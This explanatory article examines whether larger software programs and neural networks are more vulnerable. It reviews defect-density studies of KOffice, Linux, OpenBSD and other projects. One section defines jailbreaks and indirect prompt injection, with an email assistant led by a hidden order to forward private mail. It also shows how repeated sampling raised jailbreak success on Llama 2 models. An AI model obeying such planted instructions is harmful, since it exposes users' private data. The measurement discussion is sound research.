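# Does size predict vulnerability? Evidence from software and from neural networks

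## Size, flaws and attacks in programs and in neural networks

Engineers have long tended to think that large computer systems are harder to secure than small ones. Programmers make mistakes at some rate, so a longer program should contain more of them, and some will let an attacker in. Engineers therefore advise keeping the parts of a system that enforce protection small, such as the code that checks a password or decides who may open a file. Neural networks, the technology behind image recognition and chatbots, also vary in size, and people attack them too. But no programmer writes their behaviour line by line, so this reasoning may not apply to them.

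### Economy of mechanism

The classic statement of the advice is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The first, "economy of mechanism", is to keep the design "as simple and small as possible." Saltzer and Schroeder called the principle well known and said it applied to any design, but argued that it matters especially for protection.

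Most mistakes in a program show up in normal use. If it adds up an invoice wrongly, a customer complains. A mistake that opens an unwanted path to private data does not show up this way, because people doing their normal work do not try improper paths. A file server could hand any document to anyone who sends a request with a very long name, and still serve its honest users correctly for years. Saltzer and Schroeder held that finding such mistakes therefore requires line-by-line inspection of software and physical examination of hardware, and that these techniques can succeed only if the design is small and simple.

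Security is hard to test for a related reason, which Saltzer and Schroeder described as its "negative" character. A tester can try permitted actions to show that they work, but would have to anticipate every possible threat to show that nobody can do anything forbidden.

This argument is about how much work inspection takes. Saltzer and Schroeder based their principles on experience, including penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems, rather than on counts of flaws in long and short programs. In every exercise, users gained access they should not have had. Saltzer and Schroeder also described the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review but may still be sound. They asked for designs that are both simple and small. A short program can still be very intricate, and length is much easier to measure than simplicity.

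The advice applies to the code that protects the system, which may be a small part of the whole. A system's trusted computing base is all the code that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. Two operating systems of equal length can have trusted computing bases of very different sizes, because a monolithic kernel runs drivers, file systems and networking with full hardware privilege, while a microkernel runs only a minimal core that way.

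### Three claims about size

"Bigger is less secure" can mean that a larger mechanism has more flaws, that it is easier to break into, or that a break-in does more damage. Saltzer and Schroeder touched on all three, and expected their principles to reduce "both the number and the seriousness of any flaws". To limit the damage an error can do, they proposed "least privilege", the rule that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires.

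Saltzer and Schroeder used a separate term, "work factor", for the difficulty of breaking in, meaning the cost of defeating a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. A password of four letters allows 26⁴ = 456,976 combinations. That may be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second, even though the mechanism and its size are the same. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the calculation often fails for computer systems, because the attacker's real task is to search for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that will take.

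An invented example shows how the claims come apart. A clinic can choose between two programs to guard its records.

| | Short program | Long program |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Flaws an attacker could use | 2 | 40 |
| Flaws per thousand lines | 2 | 0.8 |
| Easiest way in | One malformed request from anywhere on the internet | A staff login and several weeks of work |
| What a break-in exposes | Every patient's record | One day's appointment list |

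The long program has twenty times as many flaws, yet it is harder to break into, and a successful attack does less damage. The damage can also change while the difficulty stays the same. If the clinic's engineers gave every part of the long program full access to the records, breaking in would take as much work as before but would expose every record.

Suppose the flaws in these two programs lie at random among the lines and a reader starts at the top. With *k* flaws in *n* lines, the reader can expect to meet the first one after about (*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1) lines, which is roughly 330 in the short program and 1,220 in the long one. An attacker who needs only one flaw can stop there, but a defender who wants to remove them all has to read all 1,000 or 50,000 lines. Real attackers do not read at random, and not every flaw will serve their purpose. Still, the defender's work grows with total length,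 as the 1975 argument supposes, while the attacker's search depends more on the density of flaws.

### Counting flaws in programs

Researchers usually measure a program's size in lines of code (LOC), normally leaving out blank lines and comments. One kLOC is a thousand lines. The measure is crude, because a task that takes ten lines in one programming language may take fifty in another, but the count is easy to make and anyone can repeat it.

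A defect is a mistake in a program. Researchers can't see all the defects in a large program, so they usually count the fixes that programmers made to it. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. In software, this means a defect that breaks a security property, so a misspelt menu is a defect but not a vulnerability. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. According to the same page, fixing one typically involves changing code.

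Many studies take their counts from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry, also called a CVE, has an identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. What counts as one flaw is partly a matter of convention. Under the catalogue's rules, quoted in *The CVE program's new rules* by the security company Semgrep, the number of identifiers depends on whether products share the vulnerable code. If a hundred products contain the same faulty component, the flaw gets a single identifier. If two teams independently make the same mistake, the flaws should get two. If the organisation assigning the identifiers cannot tell whether the code is shared, it should also assign separate ones, which raises the count.

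Flaw density is the number of defects or vulnerabilities divided by the number of lines of code. A program's flaw density can fall as it grows while its total number of flaws rises, so density alone does not show whether larger programs have more flaws.

### Measuring attacks on neural networks

A neural network takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of a picture or the words of a question. It combines them arithmetically with a large set of adjustable values, called parameters, to produce numbers that represent a label or the next word of a reply. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The usual measure of a network's size is its parameter count, which ranges from thousands to more than a trillion. Lines of code are a poor measure because the same short program can run a small network or a huge one. Size is also different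 from capability, which is how well a model performs general tasks.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the main terms for attacks on neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the network err, without changing the correct answer. For example, small marks on a stop sign can lead a vision system to label it a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them. For instance, an email assistant might open a message containing a hidden order to forward the user's private correspondence. NIST calls this variety "indirect" because the attacker works through a document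 or web page instead of typing to the model.

Developers can respond with adversarial training, in which they attack a model themselves and train it to resist the attacked inputs. A programmer who finds a vulnerability in a program can usually identify the faulty lines and fix them without having to fix the program's other flaws. A neural network has no equivalent faulty lines, because its response to any one input depends on a great many parameters. Training that removes one error may therefore change its response to other inputs too.

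Neural networks are also harder to inspect than programs. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may be unable to find vulnerabilities in a model's parameters by the kind of audit that is often possible for open-source code. This weakens the link to the 1975 argument, which favoured small designs because people can read them. Few people could learn much by reading even a million parameters, so if small networks are safer than large ones, the reason must be something other than ease of reading.

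Neural networks also have no natural list of flaws to count. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. On that view, nearly every model is vulnerable, and it is more useful to ask how much work an attacker must do. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targeted behaviours, on which an attack works. A model is robust if this rate is low at a stated level of attack effort.

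The number of tries matters as much as the success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies usually count the goals achieved, regardless of how many tries each one took. If a single try works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% for *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392. The number 392 comes from a real comparison of two jailbreak methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The researchers reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for the other, but the first rate was based on the best of 392 answers to each request and the second on a single answer.

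Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone on a smaller Llama 2 model. They submitted 160 unaltered requests fifty times each, with the randomness of the model's answers set high, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study that took one answer per request had reported 31% for the same model and requests. The two studies used different judges of success, so the gap is only approximate, but it is large.

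The judge, often another language model, can by itself distort a comparison. If an attack actually works on a model half the time, a judge that recognises 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes will report a success rate of 60%. A judge that recognises 70% of the successes and miscounts 10% of the failures will report 40%, although both judges are right 80% of the time. A comparison between a small model and a large one could therefore go wrong if the judge's error rates differed between the two models' answers.

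The choice of requests is also a problem, because some requests labelled "harmful" are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests that the earlier study had listed under prohibited political activities, and judged one a clear violation of the policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Answers to the acceptable requests still count as successful attacks, which inflates the success rate.

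### Found flaws and existing flaws

Every vulnerability count includes only the flaws that somebody found. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines the CVE List as the catalogue of records "identified by, or reported to" the programme. The number found depends on how many flaws exist, how many people searched, for how long and with what tools.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover vulnerabilities and which types they find. The group's monthly totals rose from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). By mid-November, the CVE count for the year had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). Much of the rise probably comes from better searching, because most software in use in August was already in use in January,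 and the flaws in it are unlikely to have doubled in seven months. New code may account for some of the increase.

Uneven searching can reverse a comparison between programs. If the clinic's short program were popular and many researchers had examined it, they might have found both of its flaws. If almost nobody had examined the long one, the catalogue might list only one of its forty flaws, making the short program look more flawed. The opposite bias is also possible, since large programs are often widely used and attract more scrutiny. The total also rises when an organisation starts reporting its flaws more diligently, even if its code hasn't changed. This is a good reason to split the counts by reporting organisation, as Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* does.

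Similarly, a low attack success rate on a neural network shows that the attacks somebody tried mostly failed, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very powerful and then quickly fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen, and they want researchers who propose a defence to try seriously to break it. Apart from errors by the judge, a measured rate is best read as a lower limit on what a more determined attacker could achieve. This matters when researchers compare models of different sizes, because they may develop an attack on a small model, which takes less compute to run, and then try it unchanged on a large one. If it fails there, the large model may be more robust, or the researchers may not have searched for an attack that works on it.

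## Module length and defect counts in KOffice and later projects

In 1971 Fumio Akiyama published the equation D = 4.86 + 0.018 × LOC, which relates the number of defects (D) in a piece of software to its lines of code (LOC). *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (Fu and Menzies, 2017) calls it the first known "size" law. *Software Metrics*, a review of the field, describes Akiyama's work as probably the first attempt to predict software quality from measurements of the code.

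Akiyama's equation applies to modules, the parts of a program that programmers treat as units, such as functions, files or classes (bundles of data with the functions that work on them). The equation gives about 6.7 defects for a module of 100 lines and about 22.9 for one of 1,000 lines. The longer module has more defects, as the usual advice assumes, but only 3.4 times as many for ten times the length, so its flaw density is lower, at 23 defects per kLOC against 67. Density falls with length because the equation adds a constant 4.86 defects to every module, regardless of its length.

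### Short modules with high defect density

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, found the same pattern in a medium-sized satellite software project written in Fortran. The shorter modules had more errors per line, which surprised them. Malaiya (2000), in *Module Size & Defect Density*, tabulates their figures:

| Module length (lines) | Number of modules | Defects per kLOC |
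|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 258 | 16.0 |
| 51–100 | 70 | 12.6 |
| 101–150 | 26 | 12.4 |
| 151–200 | 13 | 7.6 |
| 201–225 | 3 | 6.4 |

Only three modules were longer than 200 lines, so the last figure is weak evidence, but the density falls at every step. Researchers have suggested several reasons. Programmers may have taken more care over the long modules, or testers may have missed more of the errors in them. Mistakes in the connections between modules may also be spread evenly, so a short module has about as many as a long one.

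Other researchers found that defect density fell with module length up to a point and then rose again. They concluded that programmers should write medium-sized modules, an idea that became known as the Goldilocks conjecture. Their estimates of the best length ranged from 83 statements in a system written in Ada to 877 lines in one written in Jovial. Les Hatton's explanation was that short-term memory holds about seven items, and programmers make more mistakes in a module too large to fit in it.

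### The arithmetic behind the U-shaped curve

El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, argued that these curves result from how defect density is calculated. Length is the denominator of density, so a plot of density against length has length on both axes. If every module in a program had exactly two defects, a 50-line module would have 40 defects per kLOC and a 500-line module would have 4. The plot would slope steeply downwards even though length had no effect on the number of defects.

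El Emam and colleagues give a formula for the size of this effect. If defects and length are uncorrelated, the correlation between density and length is approximately

r ≈ −V_L / √(V_D² + V_L²),

where V_L and V_D are the standard deviations of length and of defects, each divided by its mean. If the two vary equally in this sense, r is about −0.71, which most researchers would regard as a strong relationship.

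The full U shape appears if defects start above zero and then rise faster than length. Take an invented program in which a module of *s* lines has 2 + *s*²/20,000 defects:

| Lines in the module | Defects | Defects per kLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 42.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 20 |
| 800 | 34 | 42.5 |

Defect density is lowest in modules of 200 lines, but the number of defects keeps rising with module length. El Emam and colleagues made the same point with data on smoking. Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of packs smoked per day, but deaths *per pack* follow a U-shaped curve that is lowest at about three-quarters of a pack a day, even though smoking more would not make the lightest smokers safer.

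Dividing by length can also hide a relationship, because the plot is flat if defects are proportional to length.

Density can still help compare ways of dividing the same amount of code. In the invented program, 800 lines have 34 defects if programmers write them as sixteen short modules, but only 16 if they write four medium ones. However, this comparison assumes that a piece cut from a long module would have as many defects as existing modules of its new length, and a density plot gives no evidence for that.

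El Emam and colleagues also tested whether the risk jumps once a class passes a certain length. They used three systems with 83, 174 and 69 classes, and counted a class as faulty if at least one failure in actual use led back to it. They compared statistical models with and without a threshold, and found no sign of a threshold in any of the systems.

### Ten KOffice programs

*Theory of relative defect proneness* (Koru, El Emam and colleagues, 2008) avoids the problem by relating defects directly to length. It studies the ten programs of KOffice, a free office suite written in C++, and treats each class as a module. The data cover 5,203 classes and run from April 1998, when developers began adding code to the public repository, to January 2006.

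Developers change open-source code often, so the length of a class varies over time. Koru and colleagues made a new entry for a class whenever somebody changed it, recording its length at that point. They counted a change as a defect fix if the developer's note on it contained the word "bug", "fix" or "defect", which gave 10,367 fixes. This method is rough because it also counts changes with notes such as "fix spelling in comment" and misses repairs described without those words.

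They analysed the entries with a Cox model, a method that medical researchers use to estimate how a patient's age or treatment affects the risk of death at any moment. Here the event was a defect fix, which can happen to the same class many times. The model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(β·f(s)),

where h(t) is the rate at which a class of length *s* receives fixes at time *t* after its creation, h₀(t) is a baseline rate, and f is a function that the researchers choose to suit the data. Plots for the ten programs looked roughly logarithmic, so they chose f(s) = ln *s*. Because e^(β·ln *s*) equals *s*^β, the rate is then proportional to *s*^β, which is a power law. If two classes share a baseline, it cancels out when one rate is divided by the other, and the ratio is simply (*s*₁/*s*₂)^β.

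The exponent β describes how risk grows with length. If β is 1, a class twice as long receives fixes at twice the rate. If β is between 0 and 1, the longer class still receives more fixes, but fewer per line. Some classes are prone to defects for reasons other than length, so Koru and colleagues gave separate baselines to classes with 0, 1–5, 6–25 and more than 25 earlier fixes.

| Program | Purpose | Defect fixes | β | Effect of doubling a class (2^β) |
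|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krita | Painting | 2,961 | 0.414 | × 1.33 |
| KSpread | Spreadsheets | 1,789 | 0.474 | × 1.39 |
| Kugar | Business reports | 112 | 0.555 | × 1.47 |
| KFilter | File conversion | 1,142 | 0.583 | × 1.50 |
| KPresenter | Presentations | 608 | 0.590 | × 1.51 |
| Karbon | Vector drawing | 1,242 | 0.592 | × 1.51 |
| KChart | Charts | 98 | 0.656 | × 1.58 |
| KWord | Word processing | 1,932 | 0.740 | × 1.67 |
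| Kivio | Flowcharts | 377 | 0.786 | × 1.72 |
| Kexi | Databases | 106 | 0.843 | × 1.79 |

In every program, longer classes received more fixes, but the increase was less than proportional. The 95% confidence interval for β lay entirely between 0 and 1 in nine of the ten programs. For Kexi, which had only 106 fixes, the interval extended slightly above 1.

With β = 0.6, a typical value, a 100-line class has (100/1,000)^0.6 ≈ 0.25 times the risk of a 1,000-line class. Ten 100-line classes contain as much code as the 1,000-line class and together have about 2.5 times its risk. This ratio is 3.9 with Krita's exponent and 1.4 with Kexi's.

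Koru and colleagues concluded that teams that can inspect only part of their code should give priority to smaller modules. A team with time to read 10,000 lines could choose 80 classes of 100 lines and 2 of 1,000, or 20 classes of 100 lines and 8 of 1,000. With Krita's exponent, the first selection carries 2.09 times the risk of the second, so the team should expect to find about twice as many defects in it. In one of two commercial systems they also examined, starting with the smallest modules was up to 341% more cost-effective than starting with the largest.

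Later researchers applied the idea to individual changes in code. Yang and colleagues reported that inspecting the smallest changes first, by various measures, found defects sooner than using models trained on past defects. Fu and Menzies repeated the work on the same six projects. When they looked at each project separately instead of averaging across them, most of the smallest-first rankings did worse than the trained models, although the gap was not large.

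### From classes to whole programs

The KOffice exponent of 0.6 describes how risk grows with the length of a class, and it doesn't determine how total risk grows with the length of a program. If developers double a program's length by adding as many new classes as it already has, with the same range of lengths, the total risk doubles. If they instead make every existing class twice as long, the total risk rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The exponent is the same in both cases, so the KOffice result does not mean that large programs have fewer defects per line than small ones.

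The model also cannot compare one program with another. The baseline rate cancels out only between classes in the same program, because each program has its own developers, testers and users, who find defects at different rates.

Splitting a 1,000-line class into ten would not necessarily multiply its defects by 2.5. Developers wrote the short classes in KOffice as separate pieces of work, and these may differ from fragments of a long class. The counting method may also make short classes look riskier than they are. If a developer repairs one mistake by changing a line in each of five classes, the method counts a fix for each class, however short.

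Finally, Koru and colleagues counted defects of every kind, so their data don't show whether vulnerabilities follow the same power law.

### Chrome, Eclipse, Firefox and NetBeans

In *Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness*, Syer, Nagappan and colleagues first repeated the KOffice analysis. The original paper left out many details of the calculation, so they tried every combination of settings until they obtained the published results. They then applied the method to two web browsers, Chrome and Firefox, and two programming tools, Eclipse and NetBeans. Each had between 1.8 and 3.5 million lines of code, whereas the largest KOffice program had about 132,000.

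The logarithmic model did not fit any of the four projects. If risk is proportional to *s*^β, a plot of the logarithm of risk against the logarithm of length should be a straight line, but all four plots were curved. Syer and colleagues suggested that the logarithm may be an approximation that breaks down for very long files. The longest file in Chrome had 73,480 lines, compared with 6,686 for the longest KOffice class. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also failed for NetBeans, whose longest file had only 6,462 lines. Syer and colleagues also suggested that the relationship between length and risk might depend on the community that develops the software.

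To deal with the curvature, they divided the files into bands by length and estimated β separately for each. In Chrome, Eclipse and Firefox, β was above 1 for the shortest files and below 1 for the rest, but the estimates for the shortest files were too uncertain to rule out a value below 1. In NetBeans, β was below 1 throughout, as in KOffice.

Syer and colleagues then changed what they were counting. The date of a fix depends partly on when somebody notices the defect, so they tried to find out when each defect entered the code. They took the lines that a fix had altered and looked up which earlier revision had last changed them. They also measured time in revisions instead of minutes, on the grounds that a defect can enter a file only when somebody revises it. This gave the following values of β:

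| Project | Short files | Medium files | Long files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1.66 (up to 116 lines) | 0.37 (116–1,097) | −1.33 (over 1,097) |
| Eclipse | 1.62 (up to 70 lines) | 0.39 (70–148) | 0.09 (over 148) |
| Firefox | 1.82 (up to 89 lines) | 0.11 (89–403) | −0.01 (over 403) |
| NetBeans | 1.74 (up to 35 lines) | 0.61 (35–245) | 0.07 (over 245) |

In Eclipse, a 60-line file had about three times the risk of a 30-line file, while doubling a file of several hundred lines raised its risk by only 6%. Syer and colleagues concluded that defect density rises with length among short files, peaks, and then falls. This upside-down U is the opposite of the Goldilocks conjecture. Their result agrees with that of Koru and colleagues for medium and long files but not for short ones.

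They described this pattern as well supported in all four projects, but the evidence from NetBeans is weaker. Its estimate of 1.74 has a standard error of 0.69, so the 95% confidence interval, about 0.4 to 3.1, includes values below 1. Chrome's results are based on only 467 defects in more than 8,000 files.

The meaning of β also depends on whether time is measured in revisions or in years. Suppose developers revise a 5,000-line file ten times as often as a 500-line file, and every revision is equally likely to introduce a defect. β is then zero when measured per revision, but the long file gains ten times as many defects each year, in proportion to its length. The low values for long files in the table therefore don't prove that those files gain fewer defects per line over time.

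### Length and complexity

Saltzer and Schroeder asked for protection mechanisms that are both simple and small. Some researchers have since argued that simplicity matters more than small size. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of branching points in a piece of code, such as "if" statements, plus one. He held that this number was more important than length, and that code scoring above 10 was more likely to be defective.

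Complicated code is usually also long. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, tested whether complexity measures improve fault prediction once length is known. They studied a C++ telecommunications framework with 174 classes, using measures such as coupling, the number of other classes a class is connected to. Taken one at a time, the measures they expected to matter predicted which classes had faults that caused failures in use, as earlier studies had reported, but none did so when they compared classes of equal length.

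They concluded that length was a confounder, a third factor that produces an apparent link between two others. Highly coupled classes might have more faults only because they are longer, just as people with grey hair have more heart disease largely because they are older.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder has to come before the thing it confounds. Engineers can measure many of these properties at least as early as length. Suppose a designer decides that a class must exchange data with twenty others. The programmer then has to write more lines to do it, and some of those lines contain mistakes. The coupling causes the length, and the length leads to the faults, so comparing only classes of equal length would remove this effect and make the designer's decision look harmless. Evanco also argued that adding length to such models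 can make them internally inconsistent.

The objection concerns causes more than prediction. If the complexity measures add nothing to a line count, the reason matters little to an engineer who only wants to know which classes to inspect, but a great deal to a designer deciding how many connections to allow.

Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, re-examined the question in 23 open-source and industrial systems. They tested whether each of seven measures was linked to defects through class length, as in the example of the twenty connections, and whether the link was stronger or weaker in longer classes. Because the test in the 1999 study was relatively likely to miss a real effect, they used a method that re-estimates the effect on many random resamples of the data.

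Coupling was the only measure for which length mediated the link to defects in most of the systems. Length also appeared to change the strength of the link between defects and fan-out, the number of other modules a class calls. Results for the other measures varied between systems. One framework with 174 classes is therefore too little to support a general rule, and Tahir and colleagues advise researchers to test for the effect of length in their own data.

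Researchers still disagree about how useful complexity measures are. *Retrospective* (2025), which looks back at a 2007 paper on predicting defects, cites an older finding by Sheppard and Ince that for much software such measures were "no more than a proxy" for lines of code, and often did worse. The 2007 paper nevertheless reported that models trained on such measures did much better than existing baselines. Both findings can be true, since a model that combines many measures may use information that no single measure provides.

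### Functions written by people and by AI

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, ran a much larger test that covered security as well as ordinary defects. They collected 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, then asked AI models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen to write a new version of each from its written description. Automatic checkers searched all the code for patterns associated with defects, and the scanner Semgrep searched it for security weaknesses.

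Longer functions had more defect warnings for every author and in every language. In Java functions written by people, the correlation between length and warnings was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. Cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting (how many "if" statements or loops sit inside one another) each had a correlation with warnings of about 0.49. After the researchers adjusted for length, these fell to 0.13 and 0.15. Length therefore accounted for most of the correlation between complexity and warnings, because a longer function has more places for a mistake.

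The measures' correlations with the number of security warnings were even weaker. After the adjustment, none exceeded 0.21 in either direction for any author or language. An engineer who already knew a function's length would learn little more about its likely weaknesses from its complexity score.

Length itself does not explain the differences between authors. The AI models' functions were roughly half as long as the human ones, yet in Python and Java a larger share of them had at least one security warning:

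| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Much of DeepSeek's high figure in Java came from two problems, sensitive information written to log files and leftover debugging code, neither of which takes many lines. Both were flagged by a pattern-matching scanner, and Improta and colleagues did not establish how many of the warnings pointed to flaws an attacker could use.

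The results for C change if only the most serious warnings are counted. The human functions had 13,565, mostly for code that might write past the end of a block of memory. DeepSeek's had 11,491, Qwen's 6,580 and OpenAI's 5,941. Qwen's total is artificially low because about 16% of its C functions were missing or too malformed for Semgrep to read. That does not explain OpenAI's low total, since its failure rate was close to the human one. Of the three models, OpenAI's produced C functions closest to the human ones in length and complexity, yet they had the fewest serious warnings.

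## Flaw counts in Linux, OpenBSD and Android as the code grew and aged

The power law that Koru and colleagues found for KOffice classes doesn't show how flaws accumulate as a whole program grows. Researchers have studied this by following three operating systems, Linux, OpenBSD and Android, through many versions. All three grew by millions of lines.

### Automatic checks of the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel grew from 105,000 lines in version 1.0 (1994) to 1.6 million in version 2.4.1 (2001), counting blank lines and comments but not code for processors outside the common x86 family. *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) examined 21 versions from this period with twelve automatic checkers, each of which looks for violations of one rule, such as the rule that a program must not use memory after releasing it. The checkers found 1,025 defects in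 all.

A checker applies the same rule to every part of the program, so the counts don't depend on where people chose to look. However, it finds only the kinds of mistake it was built to find, and Chou and colleagues did not try to identify which defects an attacker could use.

The defect rate is the number of defects divided by the number of places where a programmer could have made that mistake. A file that requests memory fifty times and twice fails to check that the request succeeded has a rate of 4%. By this measure, the worst code was in the drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate devices such as printers and network cards. Four checkers found defects in drivers at almost three times the rate in the rest of the kernel. The rate of mistakes with locks, which stop two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once, was almost seven times as high in drivers.

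Chou and colleagues suggested two reasons. Driver developers often know the device better than they know the kernel, so they misuse the kernel's functions. Also, few people own any particular device, so its driver gets little testing, while every Linux user tests the core. Neither reason depends on the length of the code. Other researchers later cited the result as evidence for isolating drivers from the kernel.

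*Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) repeated the study on versions released between 2003 and 2011. Chou and colleagues had not released their checkers, so Palix and colleagues wrote new ones from the published descriptions and first tried them on version 2.4.1. The new checkers found fewer defects there than the old ones had, but in similar places. Compared with other code, drivers again did worst on locks, with over eight times the defect rate.

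In the later versions, the relationship between size and defects was very different:

| Versions | Growth in code | Growth in defects | Defects per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.4.1 (1994–2001) | More than 17-fold | More than 33-fold | Roughly doubled |
| 2.6.0 to 3.0 (2003–2011) | 2.6-fold | 1.125-fold | Fell by 57% |

If the number of defects is proportional to a power of the kernel's length, the exponent is about 1.2 for the first period and 0.12 for the second. The effect of growth therefore changed between the periods, even within one program and for much the same kinds of defect.

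The number of defects in a program depends on how fast programmers add and fix them. Between 2003 and 2011, Linux developers added defects at an increasing rate, but the rate at which they fixed them rose slightly faster. The Btrfs file system had 36 defects when developers added it to the kernel in version 2.6.29 and 6 by version 3.0.

Drivers also no longer had the highest defect rate in the kernel. They still had the most defects, because they made up over half of the code, but from version 2.6.19 onwards their rate was about average. For most of the period, the highest rate was in the code that adapts Linux to particular types of processor. Over 90% of the defects in that code were in the parts for processors outside the x86 family, which fits the idea that little-used code gets little testing.

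Palix and colleagues credit the improvement to the attention that reviewers gave drivers, which the 2001 study had partly prompted. In version 2.6.28, developers created a separate "staging" area for immature drivers, which had a very high defect rate. But the defect rate for drivers had already fallen to the average nine versions earlier, so removing bad drivers from the main collection can't explain the improvement.

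Both studies also compared defect rates by function length. Chou and colleagues found that the longest quarter of functions had two to six times the defect rate of the shortest quarter, depending on the checker. Palix and colleagues divided the functions in version 2.4.1 more finely and found the highest rate, 1.05%, in those of 72 to 137 lines. The rate was 0.77% for longer functions and 0.49% for the shortest. Syer and colleagues found the same upside-down U in the files of other projects.

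The evidence on age is less consistent. In the 2001 study, the newest quarter of files had up to twice the defect rate of the oldest, and Chou and colleagues concluded that code "hardens" over time. But when Palix and colleagues divided files from the same version into narrower age groups, files less than eight months old had the lowest rate, 0.57%, and files between 8 and 26 months old had the highest rates.

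Defects lasted 1.8 years on average in the first study and between 2.5 and 3 years in the second. The kinds most likely to cause visible problems, such as crashes, disappeared sooner, some after about a year. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for small designs predicts this difference.

### OpenBSD's original code

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied fifteen versions of it, starting with version 2.3 from May 1998. The study collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and searched old copies of the code to find when each one first appeared.

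Of these vulnerabilities, 87, or 62%, were already present in version 2.3. Lines unchanged since that version still made up 61% of the code at the end of the study, so the oldest code had roughly its proportional share. This comparison favours newer code, however, because people had less time to find its vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter therefore also counted only those reported within four years of each version's release:

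| Version | Lines added or changed (millions) | Vulnerabilities reported within four years | Per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (all code) | 10.14 | 59 | 5.8 |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 9 | 21.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.28 | 4 | 14.3 |
| 2.6 | 1.05 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 2.7 | 0.77 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 2.23 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 5 | 7.9 |

The seven later versions together had 36 vulnerabilities in 5.78 million new or changed lines, or 6.2 per million, which is close to the figure for the original code. But the line counts for versions 2.6 and 2.9 are too high, because the method counted a renamed file with one altered line as entirely new. Without those two versions, the newer code had 9.6 vulnerabilities per million lines.

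That doesn't necessarily mean the programmers had become less careful. Version 2.4 added OpenSSL, which encrypts network traffic, and a program that negotiates encryption keys. In software like this, an ordinary mistake is more likely to be a vulnerability, and more people look for vulnerabilities. By the end of the study, these two additions accounted for 5 of the 14 vulnerabilities that entered with version 2.4.

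Ozment and Schechter also tested whether larger changes brought more vulnerabilities. The correlation was 0.53, but with only eight versions to compare, it would have had to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The data are too few to show whether the size of a change matters.

There was clearer evidence that discoveries were slowing down. Reports of vulnerabilities in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. In the best-fitting statistical model, the rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. By the same model's estimate, people had found about 68% of the vulnerabilities in the original code, which would leave roughly 40 still to find.

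Rescorla's earlier study, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no such trend and could not rule out that the discovery rate in a given piece of software stays constant for long periods. Ozment and Schechter replied that the database Rescorla used was unreliable about when each vulnerability had entered the code. They acknowledged a different weakness in their own data, which is that vulnerability reports don't record how many people were searching.

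Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities. They agreed that OpenBSD had become more secure, but found that the improvement came from removing old vulnerabilities, and that current developers do not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. They also found almost ten times the density of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser as in OpenBSD. Part of that gap may come from more thorough searching, because Firefox has many more developers.

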